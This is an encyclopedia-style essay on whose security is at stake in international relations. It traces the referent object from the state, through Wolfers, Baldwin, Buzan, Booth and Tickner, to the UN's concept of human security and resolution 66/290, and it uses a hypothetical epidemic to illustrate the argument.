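# Whose Security? From the State to Individuals and Humanity

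## What it means to ask whose security is at stake

In politics and in the study of international relations, security means the protection of something against harm. Scholars call the thing to be protected the referent object. For most of the twentieth century governments and scholars took it to be the state, and "national security" still usually means the safety of a state's independence, territory and political order. Since the 1980s a growing number of scholars, along with the United Nations and many campaigners, have argued that individual people, or humanity as a whole, should also count as referent objects. The choice matters because governments have used the word "security" to justify suspending civil liberties, going to war and moving large sums of money, as the political scientist David Baldwin pointed out in *The concept of security* (1997).

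The referent object of a security claim is easily confused with the claim's other parts. Suppose a new respiratory virus will kill 125,000 people in a country of 50 million if nothing is done. The health minister warns that the nation is in danger and asks parliament for powers to close the borders and confine people to their homes. Parliament agrees, and the army and the hospitals go to work. The referent object is the nation, because that is what the minister says is in danger. The virus is the threat, the army and the hospitals are the protectors, the minister is the speaker who raises the alarm, and parliament is the audience that accepts it. The minister could have given the same speech about the same virus but said that the elderly, or mankind, were in danger.

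One body can have several of these roles at once. The state is usually the protector, and under national security it is also the thing protected. If its police beat people for breaking quarantine, it is also a threat to those people. So even if the state protects people, a measure that makes the state safer does not necessarily make them safer.

### What security is

Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, gave a definition that later writers still start from. Wolfers distrusted the phrase "national security" because people could use it to make whatever policy they already favoured sound attractive, but the underlying idea seemed clear enough. Security concerns values a nation has already acquired, such as independence, territory, wealth or rank. Objectively, it is "the absence of threats to acquired values"; subjectively, it is the absence of fear that someone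 will attack them. A nation can have more or less of either.

Objective and subjective security often differ. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees against Germany. Other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of how secure France was. Wolfers conceded that nobody can fully provide one, because the chance of a future attack is always a matter of judgement. In the epidemic, the country is objectively insecure but feels quite safe during the weeks before anyone notices the virus. A year later, when everyone has been vaccinated, the country may be objectively secure while its people are still afraid.

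Wolfers also saw that the word "national" in "national security" implies that a policy puts the nation ahead of individuals, groups within the nation, or mankind. Which of these people contrast with the nation has changed over time. In the 1930s, Americans who appealed to the national interest wanted policy makers to put it above the interests of powerful business groups. By 1952, those who appealed to it were complaining that policy makers cared too much about all of mankind. People were therefore arguing about whose interests should come first well before the academic literature on referent objects appeared.

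Baldwin adopted Wolfers's definition of security but reworded "absence of threats" as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He did so to account for earthquakes. A building code makes people more secure without making an earthquake less likely, which is hard to explain if security means the absence of threats. The new wording also fits the epidemic, because extra hospital beds reduce the damage from a virus even though they don't stop it from emerging.

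On Baldwin's account two questions fix what security means in a given case, and five more are necessary before anyone can compare one security policy with another. The minister, thinking of the state, might answer the seven like this:

1. **For whom?** The state.
2. **For which values?** A working government, public order and an army fit to fight.
3. **How much?** Enough that no ministry or garrison loses more than a tenth of its staff at once.
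4. **From what threats?** The virus, and any neighbour tempted to exploit the disorder.
5. **By what means?** Closed borders, home confinement, and vaccine for soldiers and officials first.
6. **At what cost?** A large part of the year's trade, and everyone's freedom of movement.
7. **Over what period?** Eighteen months.

Not every discussion needs to specify all seven. Baldwin thought that serious communication usually requires some indication of how much security is meant, for which actors and which of their values, and against which threats. Means, costs and time become relevant when someone has to choose between policies.

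Writers disagree about whether security comes in degrees. Baldwin quotes an American general, Jacob Devers, who held that a half-secure country is not secure at all. If that were right, there would be no point at which to stop spending on security. Baldwin replies that absolute security is unattainable and that people do not act as though they want it: prehistoric people may have sheltered in caves, but they came out to look for food. Security has diminishing returns, so a sensible government buys more only while the next unit is worth more than what the same money would do elsewhere. Wolfers argued that no security policy is beyond moral judgement, because every one sacrifices other values.

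Baldwin kept importance out of his definition of security. Some writers define security as the protection of "vital interests" or "core values", which settles in advance that it outranks everything else. Advocates do something similar when they present what they want as a security need. Baldwin's examples include navies that want frigates and educators that want scholarships. Securitization occurs when a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures, and an audience accepts that claim.

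Baldwin wrote mainly about states but held that most of his analysis applies, with suitable adjustments, to an individual, a family, a society, a state, the international system or humanity. Any of these is an acceptable answer to "security for whom?" when defining the concept, and the right one depends on the research question. Barry Buzan, whose *People, States and Fear* was the main theoretical treatment of security at the time, had argued that the question has no simple answer because there are many states and individuals, and their security is interdependent. He thought the search for a referent object had to go together with a search for the conditions that make it secure. Baldwin replied that this confuses two tasks, since one has to know what security is, and for whom, before looking for what produces it.

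Baldwin seems right on the logic, but Buzan's worry still matters for policy. A patient in the epidemic depends on a hospital, which depends on a budget, which depends on a government that has not collapsed. Someone who names the individual as the referent object may still spend much of the money on the state, but for a different reason and with a different standard for judging whether it was spent well.

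### One epidemic, three referent objects

Suppose that advisers warn the government of three dangers. The first is the virus in its present form, which will kill 125,000 people at home and, at the same rates among 8 billion people, 20 million worldwide. The second is sickness in the garrisons on a disputed border, where a hostile neighbour might seize a province and perhaps 5,000 people would die. The third is a one in 100,000 chance that the virus mutates into a form that kills everybody.

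If the state is the referent object, the garrisons probably come first. Losing 125,000 people, a quarter of one per cent of the population, would be terrible, but a government can survive it with its institutions and borders intact, whereas national security policy exists to prevent the loss of a province. The mutation would destroy the state and kill everyone in it, but few defence planners would rank it first at those odds.

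If the referent object is individuals, and every person in the world counts equally, the present virus is by far the greatest danger, with 20 million deaths. The mutation comes second, because a one in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80,000. The border war comes last even if it is certain to happen. The order changes again if the referent object is the species. The present virus leaves 99.75 per cent of humanity alive and the border war leaves even more, so only the mutation threatens the species' survival.

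The advisers can agree on every fact and still arrive at these three rankings. I chose the numbers to make the rankings differ.

 A virus that killed a third of the people it infected would stand at or near the top of every list.

What counts as success also depends on whose security is at stake. A government that thinks in terms of the state could record a success with 125,000 dead if the ministries kept working and the border held. Someone who thinks in terms of individuals would count the dead, and would then have to specify which individuals, since Baldwin allows the answer to be some, most or all of them. Confinement may cut the national death toll while day labourers in the poorest district go hungry. For the species, success means reducing the odds of extinction from one in 100,000 to something smaller, which nobody can observe directly and which most of the time looks like nothing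 happening.

The state can protect itself with its own army, border police and health ministry. Individuals need clinics, local councils and relief agencies, and may need help from abroad if their own government is harming them. Humanity as a whole has no obvious protector. A virus could mutate dangerously in any country, so whoever monitors it needs samples from all of them. More generally, Christopher Daase (2010) writes in *National, Societal, and Human Security* that global security has only an overstretched United Nations behind it, and that when many bodies could in principle act, each tends to leave the burdensome decisions to the others.

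A vaccine would serve all three referent objects, but secrecy would not. A government might hide the outbreak for three weeks to keep its neighbour from learning about the sick garrisons, and it would have a respectable national security case for doing so. But for patients, and for anyone trying to track the virus across the world, those three weeks are the most important.

### Widening, deepening and other extensions

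Scholars say the concept of security has both widened and deepened. Widening adds new kinds of threat, such as economic, environmental or health threats. Deepening adds new referent objects, both above and below the state. A defence ministry that stockpiles vaccine to keep its army fit has widened its agenda without deepening it. An organisation that protects villagers from marauding soldiers has only deepened its agenda, because armed violence is the oldest kind of threat and only the referent object is new.

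Historically, widening was the easier of the two. Buzan and Hansen's *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009) describes a field that spent most of the Cold War on nuclear weapons and the Soviet threat. Pressure to widen the agenda grew from the 1970s. Economic and environmental security gained a place in the later Cold War, and societal, food and human security (the security of individual people) followed in the 1990s. Much of this work still treated the state as the thing to be protected, and only some of it challenged that assumption. Richard Ullman's 1983 definition, which Daase quotes, shows how far the agenda could widen without challenging it. Ullman counted as a threat to national security anything that drastically and quickly lowers the quality of life of a state's inhabitants, or that significantly narrows the choices open to its government or to private groups within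 it. The imaginary epidemic easily meets this definition, but as a threat to national security.

The historian Emma Rothschild gave a fuller account in "What Is Security?", an essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Quest for World Order* (1995). Rothschild distinguished four directions in which the idea of security had been extended. It had moved down from nations to groups and individuals, and up to the international system and the natural environment; both of these are deepening. It had moved sideways from military matters to economic, social and environmental ones, which is widening. Responsibility for providing security had also spread from states to international bodies, local governments, private organisations, the press and even markets. Neither "deepening" nor "widening" covers this last change, which concerns who provides security. Rothschild traced many of these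 supposedly new ideas to the eighteenth century.

Daase instead distinguishes several dimensions along which the concept of security has expanded from the narrow, military idea that prevailed in the 1950s. The referent object shifted from the state to society and then to the individual. The issue area grew from military to economic, ecological and humanitarian concerns. The spatial dimension runs from national through regional and international to global security. These dimensions can vary independently, so one can speak of a regional environmental danger or of a global financial danger to particular states.

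Daase's remaining dimension, how people conceive of danger, has no counterpart in Rothschild's scheme, and Daase regards it as arguably the most important. During the Cold War, danger usually meant a threat, which analysts gauged from an enemy's intentions and military capabilities. The oil crises of the 1970s drew attention to vulnerability, meaning a society's exposure to disruption from any source. After the Cold War, discussion shifted to risk, which includes dangers that do not yet exist. A virus fits the idea of a threat badly because it has no intentions, but a shortage of hospital beds is a vulnerability, and a mutation that has not yet happened is a risk. Daase warns that thinking in terms of risk encourages governments to act before a danger is visible, and so to intrude on the rights of their citizens and the sovereignty of other states.

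Daase's scale of referent objects does not list humanity separately. Daase includes it under the heading of space, as global security, which refers to human beings all over the world. Rothschild extends security upward to the international system and the natural environment. Either scheme can cover the 20 million people the virus would kill, but the extinction of the species would have to be classified as a very large number of individual deaths or as damage to a system.

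## Why the state came first, and the arguments for looking past it

### How "national security" became the standard term

People spoke of security as belonging to individuals long before it became the business of defence ministries. In 1789 French revolutionaries listed it with liberty and property among the natural rights of man, and in 1793 they defined it as society's protection of each member's person, rights and possessions. In 1934 Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the security of the country's men, women and children came first among his aims. He meant homes, work and insurance against misfortune, and Congress passed the Social Security Act a year later.

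States wanted security too, as the French demands for guarantees against Germany show, but scholars between the wars mostly studied war, and few studied national security as a subject. The largest product of that research was *A Study of War* (1942) by the political scientist Quincy Wright, who, as Baldwin (1996) recalls, treated war as a disease to cure rather than a tool for governments to use. The research barely covered what any one nation should do to protect itself.

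The Second World War convinced American planners that the country could no longer wait for a war before preparing for it, and that preparation involved diplomacy, industry, science and intelligence as well as the army and navy. "Defence" seemed too narrow a word for all this, and in 1945 James Forrestal, the navy secretary, told senators that he was deliberately saying "security" instead. Two years later the National Security Act created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency. The new term covered many more means of protection, but what was to be protected was the nation, which in practice meant the state.

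Universities followed. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, describes how civilians entered military planning during the war, and how a "Golden Age" of research followed between 1955 and 1965. Economists, physicists and mathematicians asked how a state could use nuclear weapons as instruments of policy when any exchange might destroy it. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Defense Department. These researchers had little reason to ask whose security was at stake. The older, personal sense of "security" survived mainly in human rights law, where the Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone a right to "security of person".

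### The argument for the state

Because the state's priority seemed obvious, its defenders rarely spelled out the reasons. Krause and Williams (1996), in *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies*, reconstructed them in order to criticise neorealism, the theory that explains world politics by the competition of states with no government above them. Stripped down, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

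1. Only states can protect people on a large scale.
2. If a state falls, its people lose the means to every other good.
3. So the survival of the state comes first.

The first premise rests on how many tasks protection involves. Someone has to run and pay for courts, police, armies, border posts and flood defences, and make them work together. Ian Loader and Neil Walker, as summarised in an essay on the website E-International Relations, argue that only the state can take on and coordinate all these tasks. In their view, others may do some of the work, but the state must have precedence over them.

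The usual authority for the second premise is Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) after the English Civil War. Hobbes argued that without a common power that everyone fears, nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Somalia is a modern example. After its government collapsed in 1991, rival militias fought over ports and food convoys, and more than 200,000 people died in the famine that followed.

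Under this argument, the state has priority because it protects people, and there is no claim that it matters for its own sake. The conclusion therefore holds only as far as the state does protect them. Hobbes accepted this, and wrote that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

The second premise also conflates the end of a particular state with the collapse of public order. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, but courts and pensions kept working under two new governments. Somalia kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations while public order disappeared. People need a working state, but not necessarily the one they have, and this is a weaker claim than a government makes when it says that its own survival must come first.

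Even a working state is only one necessity among several. Baldwin pointed out that life without breathable air would also be nasty and short, yet nobody concludes that air should come first in every budget. A necessity becomes an urgent priority when it is running out.

### States that kill their own people

How often states kill the people they are meant to protect depends partly on how the killings are counted. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden, keeps the most widely used count. It separates fighting between organised parties from "one-sided violence". *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or a formally organised group, causing at least 25 deaths in a year.

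The comparison for 2025 favours the traditional view. At least 94,700 people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, one of eight conflicts between states, according to Uppsala University's summary of the year's data (*UCDP*, 2026). One-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians, killed about 76,500 people, but governments were responsible for only about 5,900 of those deaths (Rustad, *Conflict Trends*, 2026). The war therefore killed about sixteen times as many people as all governments did in recorded one-sided violence.

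Most of the other one-sided killings took place in Sudan, especially when a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, captured the city of El Fasher. A defender of the state can cite this massacre as evidence that civilians need a state to protect them, since it came after the national army had lost the city. But the force grew out of militias that Sudan's government had armed in Darfur two decades earlier.

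The balance shifts over a longer period. Our World in Data, which charts the Uppsala figures, puts deaths in interstate conflicts from 1989 to 2025 at 510,000. UCDP records that government troops and paramilitaries in Rwanda systematically killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu civilians for a hundred days in 1994, and most estimates of the dead run from 500,000 to 800,000. This one genocide, which a government directed against its own citizens, killed about as many people as 37 years of wars between states, or more. Genocides on this scale are rare, so a comparison based on any single year will nearly always miss them.

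The dataset also leaves out much of what governments do to their people. Pettersson excludes extrajudicial killings in custody, such as the murder of a prisoner by guards in a state prison, and governments that kill fewer than 25 civilians in a year. When reports conflict and none is clearly more reliable, the researchers usually take the lower figure. Civilians who die under bombardment may appear among the battle deaths. Rustad lists the bombing of Gaza among the main causes of battle deaths in 2025. Our World in Data notes that the data cover only direct violence, which excludes deaths from famine and disease even when a conflict causes them.

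That last exclusion lowers the death tolls of wars and bad governments, but it omits peacetime starvation entirely. Hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, and on some estimates more than two million, died in the famine of the 1990s. The state kept its territory, its army and its ruling family, so the traditional measures would have counted it as a success. *Changes in the Security Agenda* (Nguyen, 2011) cites North Korea and Rwanda as states that could secure their territory without securing their people.

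None of this refutes the first premise. It may well be that only states can protect people on a large scale, but a particular state may still fail to do so.

### When one state's arms make everyone less safe

Even if every government protected its people faithfully, putting each state's survival first could leave all of them worse off. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950.

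If two neighbouring countries have 100 tanks each, and an attacker needs three tanks for every two the defender has, neither can invade. One government then buys 60 more as a margin of safety. It does not plan to invade, but its 160 tanks are enough to do so, and the neighbour cannot know its intentions. The neighbour therefore buys 60 as well, and while it is catching up, it has a reason to strike first. Once it has caught up, the ratio is back where it started, but both countries are poorer and a war would do more damage.

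Neorealists accept this reasoning and regard the dilemma as a tragedy that states cannot escape. A state might do better in the long run by cooperating, but it cannot safely assume that others will cooperate too. Krause and Williams reply that the dilemma depends on what states believe about one another. The Pentagon does not worry about British and French nuclear weapons, although they could destroy American cities. States arm in response to weapons that they believe another state might plausibly use against them, and those beliefs can change.

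In 1982 an international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published *Common Security*. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on the United States. The report argued that in the nuclear age neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense, because any measure that frightened the adversary raised the chance of a war neither would survive. Each side therefore had an interest in the other feeling secure. The report's proposals included withdrawing battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip 150 kilometres deep on each side of the line dividing Europe, because commanders there might otherwise have had to fire them early or lose them to an advancing army.

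Common security changed how states pursue security but kept the state as the referent object, the thing to be secured. Krause and Williams therefore class it with the approaches that still centre on states. Much of its appeal is that a government can adopt it for wholly selfish reasons, but it offers nothing to people whose own government threatens them. Some thinkers of the early nuclear age had already gone further and treated humanity itself as the thing at risk.

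### From Ullman to Tickner

In 1983 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, argued against defining national security in military terms. He defined a threat as something that could cause a sudden fall in the quality of life or a serious loss of choices, so a threat need not involve an enemy. A famine would count as a sudden fall, but soil that loses a little fertility every year would not. Nguyen quotes Ullman's warning that when governments attend only to military threats, this focus "reduces their total security".

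On a literal reading of Ullman's definition, a government that ruined its own people within a year would itself be a threat to national security. Ullman did not pursue this consequence, and most readers missed it because of the word "national". The article is remembered for adding population growth and scarce resources to the list of dangers.

Barry Buzan's *People, States and Fear* came out in the same year, with a much enlarged edition in 1991. Buzan sorted threats into five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental) and examined security at three levels (the individual, the state and the international system). He called the individual the "irreducible basic unit" to which the idea of security applies, and he openly acknowledged that a state can endanger its citizens in many ways, from unjust laws and policing to the wars it starts.

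Yet Buzan kept the state at the centre. Individuals want incompatible things, so a policy cannot be made by adding up their separate securities. Their safety also depends heavily on political structures that they cannot change alone. The state is where pressures from below and from outside meet, and it has the authority and resources to respond to both. Buzan thought some states were better suited to this role than others. He called a state "strong" if its people broadly accepted its institutions and the idea behind it, however small its army, and he recognised that in a weak state "national security" may mean little more than the security of whoever holds the capital.

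In *The Concept of Security and International Relations Theory*, Walker (1988) found Buzan's framework more open than most but still preoccupied with states. Walker argued that dividing politics into levels separates things that a theory of the state should explain together. A debt crisis, for instance, involves foreign lenders, a finance ministry and a family that can no longer afford food. Walker also complained that Buzan's book largely overlooked people whose own state had become a major threat to them. That seems slightly unfair, since Buzan described such threats at length, but he did not use them to decide whose security came first.

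Ken Booth, who taught international politics at Aberystwyth in Wales, argued for looking past the state in *Security and emancipation* (1991). He took up Kant's principle that people are ends and never merely means, and added that states are only means. He gave several reasons for not basing a theory of security on states. Some do not try to provide security, and he asked what anyone gains by treating the regimes of Hitler, Stalin or Saddam Hussein as the thing to protect. States also differ too much, from the United States to Tuvalu, to support one general theory. Booth compared even a good state to a house. The occupants have to maintain it, but it makes no sense to spend so much on keeping out floods and burglars that they go hungry.

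Booth's comparison of the state to a house is his best argument, though it proves less than he wanted. It shows that the occupants matter more than the building, but they may still have to repair the roof first in a storm. Defenders of the state can therefore agree with Booth that people matter more than the state and still disagree with him about nearly every budget.

His example of the missile base at Greenham Common, in southern England, is harder to reconcile with a state-centred view of security. Margaret Thatcher wanted nuclear missiles to guarantee British sovereignty against Soviet occupation. The women who camped outside the base argued that nuclear war was the greater danger, because people could survive a foreign occupation but not a nuclear war. They fixed family photographs and teddy bears to the fence to show what was at stake. Thatcher could reply that the missiles made both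 occupation and nuclear war less likely. If they did not, which loss was worse depended on whether one put the British state or its people first.

Booth equated security with emancipation, by which he meant freeing people from constraints, such as war, poverty, poor education and political oppression, that stop them doing what they would freely choose. He also thought that war between states was in historical decline. That looked reasonable when he gave the paper as a lecture in December 1990, but Uppsala recorded eight interstate conflicts in 2025, the most for any year since 1946. His confidence that military matters could become a minor part of the subject depended on that forecast, though his moral argument does not.

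Krause and Williams argued that facts alone could not settle what counts as a security problem. Writers on the environment produced evidence of ecological damage and concluded that it was a security problem. The political scientist Marc Levy accepted that the damage might be real but defined security as protection of a nation's most important values against the actions of foreigners, which excludes most environmental damage. Each side had chosen a referent object before looking at the evidence. On Krause and Williams's account, the traditional choice makes security a matter of citizenship, in which danger comes from outside and reaches people through their state. The theory therefore leaves out citizens tortured by their own police.

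J. Ann Tickner's *Gender in International Relations* (1992) found another assumption in the traditional picture. Hobbes imagined a state of nature full of wary, self-sufficient adults, and realists (the wider school to which neorealists belong) imagined states the same way. Tickner observed that if everyone had lived like this, nobody would have raised children and the human race would have ended within a generation, so cooperation and care must have existed from the start. By leaving them out, the traditional picture treats a certain idea of manliness as human nature.

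Tickner also questioned the bargain in which men fight and the state protects women and children. War kills and displaces women in large numbers, and a woman whose husband beats her gains little from a well-guarded frontier, especially if the law treats what happens at home as private. She wanted a definition of security that covered military, economic and sexual violence. Cynthia Enloe had shown in 1989 how much the everyday running of the military relies on women. In *Critical Security Studies*, Peoples and Vaughan-Williams (2010) describe her research on military bases, which depend on the unpaid domestic work of soldiers' wives to be accepted in nearby towns.

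Tickner's argument weakens the first premise more than Booth's does. Much everyday protection comes from families and neighbours, and the state may fail to stop violence even when it orders none. But the usual remedies, such as enforceable laws, trained police and shelters, still mostly require a state.

### The replies of Walt and Ayoob

Stephen Walt thought that widening security studies would ruin it. He defined the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. If poverty, AIDS and environmental hazards count as security issues, he argued, then child abuse and recessions could count too, and a field that contains all of these has no common theory or method. He accepted that these problems were important but thought that calling them security issues would make them harder to solve, since someone who understands deterrence has no special insight into recessions. He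 also argued that war had not gone away and that it would be irresponsible for scholars to neglect it. Uppsala's figures support his claim that war persists. Ole Wæver raised a different objection, about the effect of calling a problem a security issue.

Walt's case is strong against widening the field to more kinds of threat, but much weaker against deepening it to cover victims other than the state. His own definition of the field includes the ways force affects individuals, so it already covers research on why soldiers massacre villagers. Coherence requires some limit on the kinds of threat studied, but it does not require that the state be the victim. Walt treated national security as the field's purpose without arguing for it at any length, as Krause and Williams complained.

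Mohammed Ayoob, a political scientist who wrote mainly about what was then called the Third World, shared the critics' concern for people's safety but argued that Booth and others took for granted the kind of state they had at home. Western European governments spent centuries disarming rivals, collecting taxes and winning acceptance, often with great brutality. Governments that became independent after 1945 have had a few decades, and outsiders expect them to respect rights that the early European states never recognised. Many of their people are in danger because the government is too weak to stop armed groups, settle disputes or govern distant provinces. A stronger state may help these people most, and a policy that undermines a weak government in the name of the individual could leave them without protection.

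Ayoob dismissed equating security with emancipation as "semantic jugglery". He warned that if emancipation includes every ethnic group's right to its own state, it invites disorder across much of the world. Freeing the Kurds of northern Iraq from Baghdad, or the Chechens from Moscow, did not necessarily make either people safer. The Kurdish case only partly supports him. The two main Kurdish parties fought a civil war in the mid-1990s, but in 1988 the Iraqi government had killed at least 50,000 Kurds in a single campaign. Many Kurds would have had good reason to prefer the Kurdish parties' weaker authority to Baghdad's.

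Ayoob's argument is most vulnerable in its definition of security, which covers threats to a country's governing regime as well as to its territory and institutions. Booth had already noted that Third World governments used "national security" as a cover for repression, and a ruler can always describe a protest as an obstacle to state-building. Ayoob knew that building a state is violent and hoped the violence would eventually bring order, but the people who suffer it have no guarantee that it will. In July 2025 Syria's new government moved to take control of the semi-autonomous province of Suwayda, where Druze and Bedouin groups were fighting. Ayoob thought a state must perform this kind of task, but UCDP's *Government of Syria* records that government forces and their allies killed Druze civilians in the process.

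## Human security: protecting individual people

Booth and Tickner wanted security to start from people, but they wrote mainly for other scholars. The idea reached governments through the *Human Development Report 1994*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The report proposed "human security", which takes individual people as the referent object, and gave it a definition, a list of threats and a source of funding. Its chief architect was Mahbub ul Haq, an economist and former finance minister of Pakistan.

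### UNDP's definition

UNDP defined human security as both "safety from such chronic threats as hunger, disease and repression" and "protection from sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of daily life". A family that goes hungry every spring lacks the first, and a family that has always eaten well lacks the second if one factory closure could leave it with nothing. UNDP distinguished human security from human development, which it defined as widening the range of choices people have. People are secure when they can make those choices safely and be fairly confident of still having them tomorrow.

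UNDP identified four characteristics of human security. It is universal, because unemployment, crime and pollution threaten people in rich countries as well as poor ones. Its components are interdependent, since the effects of famine, disease and drug trafficking cross borders. It is easier to achieve through early prevention than later intervention. UNDP put the cost of HIV and AIDS in the 1980s at about $240 billion, and thought a few billion spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped to contain the disease. Finally, human security is people-centred, meaning it concerns how people live and how freely they can make choices.

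Most threats, in UNDP's view, fall into seven categories:

| Category | What people need | Typical threats |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | An assured basic income, from work or a public safety net | Unemployment, insecure jobs, inflation |
| Food | Physical and economic access to basic food at all times | Loss of land, work or income |
| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care | Infections, unsafe water, dangerous childbirth |
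| Environmental | A healthy physical environment | Deforestation, air pollution, spreading desert |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence | Torture, war, crime, domestic violence, suicide |
| Community | Safe membership of a family or ethnic group | Ethnic violence, oppressive customs |
| Political | A government that respects basic rights | Repression, censorship |

Food shows most clearly what changes when the referent object is a person. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although Bengal had 9 per cent more grain per head than in 1941. A wartime boom had pushed up prices, and farm labourers could no longer afford to eat. An official who judged food security by total supply would have seen no shortage. UNDP therefore asked whether each person could grow, buy or otherwise obtain food. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work on famines had established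 this argument, was a consultant on its report.

The categories overlap. A farmer whose well runs dry loses water, crops and income, so the problem falls under at least three of them. Gasper and Gómez (2014), in *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, suggest that the list has lasted because many of the categories match the portfolios of government ministries. They add that UNDP never intended anyone to study each category in isolation.

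UNDP's treatment of nuclear war is harder to defend. UNDP argued that most people feel insecure because of worries about daily life rather than dread of a cataclysm, and it described "collective suicide" with nuclear weapons as "always exaggerated". People probably do worry more about their jobs than about missiles, but that doesn't show which is more dangerous. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people, so the definition of human security gives no reason to leave it out. UNDP gave it little weight because it judged that the end of the Cold War had greatly reduced the danger.

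### The peace dividend

Haq also saw an opportunity in the end of the Cold War. He had founded UNDP's Human Development Report Office. Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, describes him working in New York as the new order emerged and looking for a wider setting for his ideas about development. UNDP estimated that governments had cut military spending by an average of 3.6 per cent a year between 1987 and 1994, saving $935 billion in total. Haq wanted this "peace dividend" spent on health, schools and jobs, but most of it seemed to have gone into reducing budget deficits.

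The hope of spending on welfare instead of weapons was much older. *Global Governance and Human Security* (2024) traces human security partly to Cold War debates about disarmament and development. It also quotes the American peace campaigner Jane Addams, who in 1922 named "security from attack" and "security from starvation" as two of the earliest human instincts.

UNDP proposed putting future military savings into a global human security fund. Developing countries would spend 20 per cent of their budgets on basic human needs, and donors would devote 20 per cent of their aid to the same purpose. A new Economic Security Council at the UN would oversee the response to threats such as poverty and unemployment. UNDP also compared arms purchases with what else the money could have bought. Nigeria, for example, had ordered 80 British tanks for a sum that could have immunised all two million of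 its unimmunised children and paid for family planning for nearly 17 million couples.

This comparison is persuasive only if the tanks added little safety. Nigeria faced no likely invasion, so the vaccines look like a much better purchase. The choice would be less obvious for a country with a hostile army on its border, even to someone who cared only about individuals.

Little came of the plan. The 1995 World Summit for Social Development in Copenhagen endorsed the 20 per cent targets only for interested countries, and the UN never created the new council. Military spending began to rise again in the late 1990s and reached about $2.7 trillion by 2024.

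### The vital core, and the dispute between broad and narrow

Japan's government took up the broad idea. It paid for a UN trust fund for human security and initiated an independent commission led by Sen and Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees. The commission's report, *Human Security Now* (2003), defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives", a set of elementary rights and freedoms, in ways that also leave people freer and better able to fulfil themselves. Threats to this core must be severe and widespread but need not be sudden, so they include chronic destitution as well as war.

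This definition excludes a slightly lower salary, which UNDP's phrase "hurtful disruptions" might have included. The Commission also emphasized empowerment more, meaning people's ability to protect themselves and take part in decisions. After a civil war, for example, peacekeepers might protect residents and aid agencies might feed them, but residents might also help plan how their town is rebuilt and policed.

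The Commission refused to list what the vital core contains, because people in different societies consider different things vital. This respects local judgement but conflicts with the Commission's reason for focusing on individuals, which is that a household or an ethnic group may discriminate against its own members, especially women. If a community's leaders decide what is vital, they may leave out a girl's schooling or her right to refuse a marriage. Some fixed minimum, perhaps drawn from human rights law, seems necessary to protect her.

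Canada and Norway preferred a narrower definition of human security as safety from violence. In 1999 they brought together like-minded governments, including Chile, Jordan, Mali and Thailand, in the Human Security Network. The two countries had already helped negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and the network went on to work on small arms and child soldiers. Much of the attraction was that these problems were specific and had identifiable remedies. Gasper (2011), in *Concepts of Human Security*, places the Canadian and Norwegian definitions at the narrow end of the range, Japan's near the broad end, and the Commission's in between.

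Death tolls support the broad version of human security. The Commission counted more than 800,000 deaths a year from violence, compared with more than 22 million preventable deaths from accidents and illness in 2001. If individuals are what matters, it is hard to see why a child's death from measles should count for less than a child's death from a mine. A supporter of the narrow version can answer that health ministries and aid agencies already worked on measles, while few institutions were dedicated to civilians in wars. That may justify a division of labour, but disease is still as much a threat to the child.

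The two sides also differed over means. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, defended NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia on human security grounds because Serbian forces were attacking civilians in Kosovo, while Japan concentrated on development projects. Canada's definition of human security covered fewer threats than Japan's but was more likely to involve force. This alarmed governments that were more worried about intervention than about how many threats the definition covered.

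### What UN members agreed in 2012

At a summit in 2005, UN members promised to discuss and define human security, which took them seven years. The United Nations reported that several speakers in a June 2012 debate said human security must never include the use or threat of force, and that many wanted no link with the responsibility to protect. Under that principle, outsiders may act when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from atrocities.

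The UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), usually known as resolution 66/290, passed without a vote that September. It adopted the broad view of human security that Japan's side favoured, describing it as an approach to help member states identify and address widespread challenges to "the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people". Under the resolution, all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want, and responses should be preventive, centred on people and suited to local conditions.

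Most of the remaining text sets limits on the concept. Human security does not involve force, the threat of force or coercion. It is distinct from the responsibility to protect, does not replace state security and creates no new legal obligations. Governments keep the primary role in ensuring their citizens' survival, livelihood and dignity, and other countries support them at their request. Even projects paid for by the trust fund need the consent of the state where they take place.

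These conditions suit a government that wants to protect its people but lacks money or expertise, though they offer little to people whose government is the threat. In Suwayda in 2025, other countries could have supported the Druze under this resolution only if Syria's government, whose forces were killing Druze civilians, had asked them to. Human rights treaties and the Security Council's powers still applied, but human security added nothing to them. The Assembly had accepted individuals as the ones to be protected but left each state in charge of protecting them.

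The resolution's limits excluded the hardest cases, but they may also explain why the idea of human security gained general acceptance and survived. A definition that permitted intervention would almost certainly have split the Assembly, and poor governments might then have refused projects labelled "human security".

### Armies, surveys and the feeling of insecurity

Canada's Conservative government, elected in 2006, largely dropped the term "human security", but its use spread elsewhere. *History of Human Security* (Brach and Sheldon, 2026) traces its adoption by international and regional organisations, which have adapted it to military operations as well as to development and humanitarian work. NATO, for example, adopted a human security approach in 2022 that covers harm to civilians, human trafficking and sexual violence in conflict.

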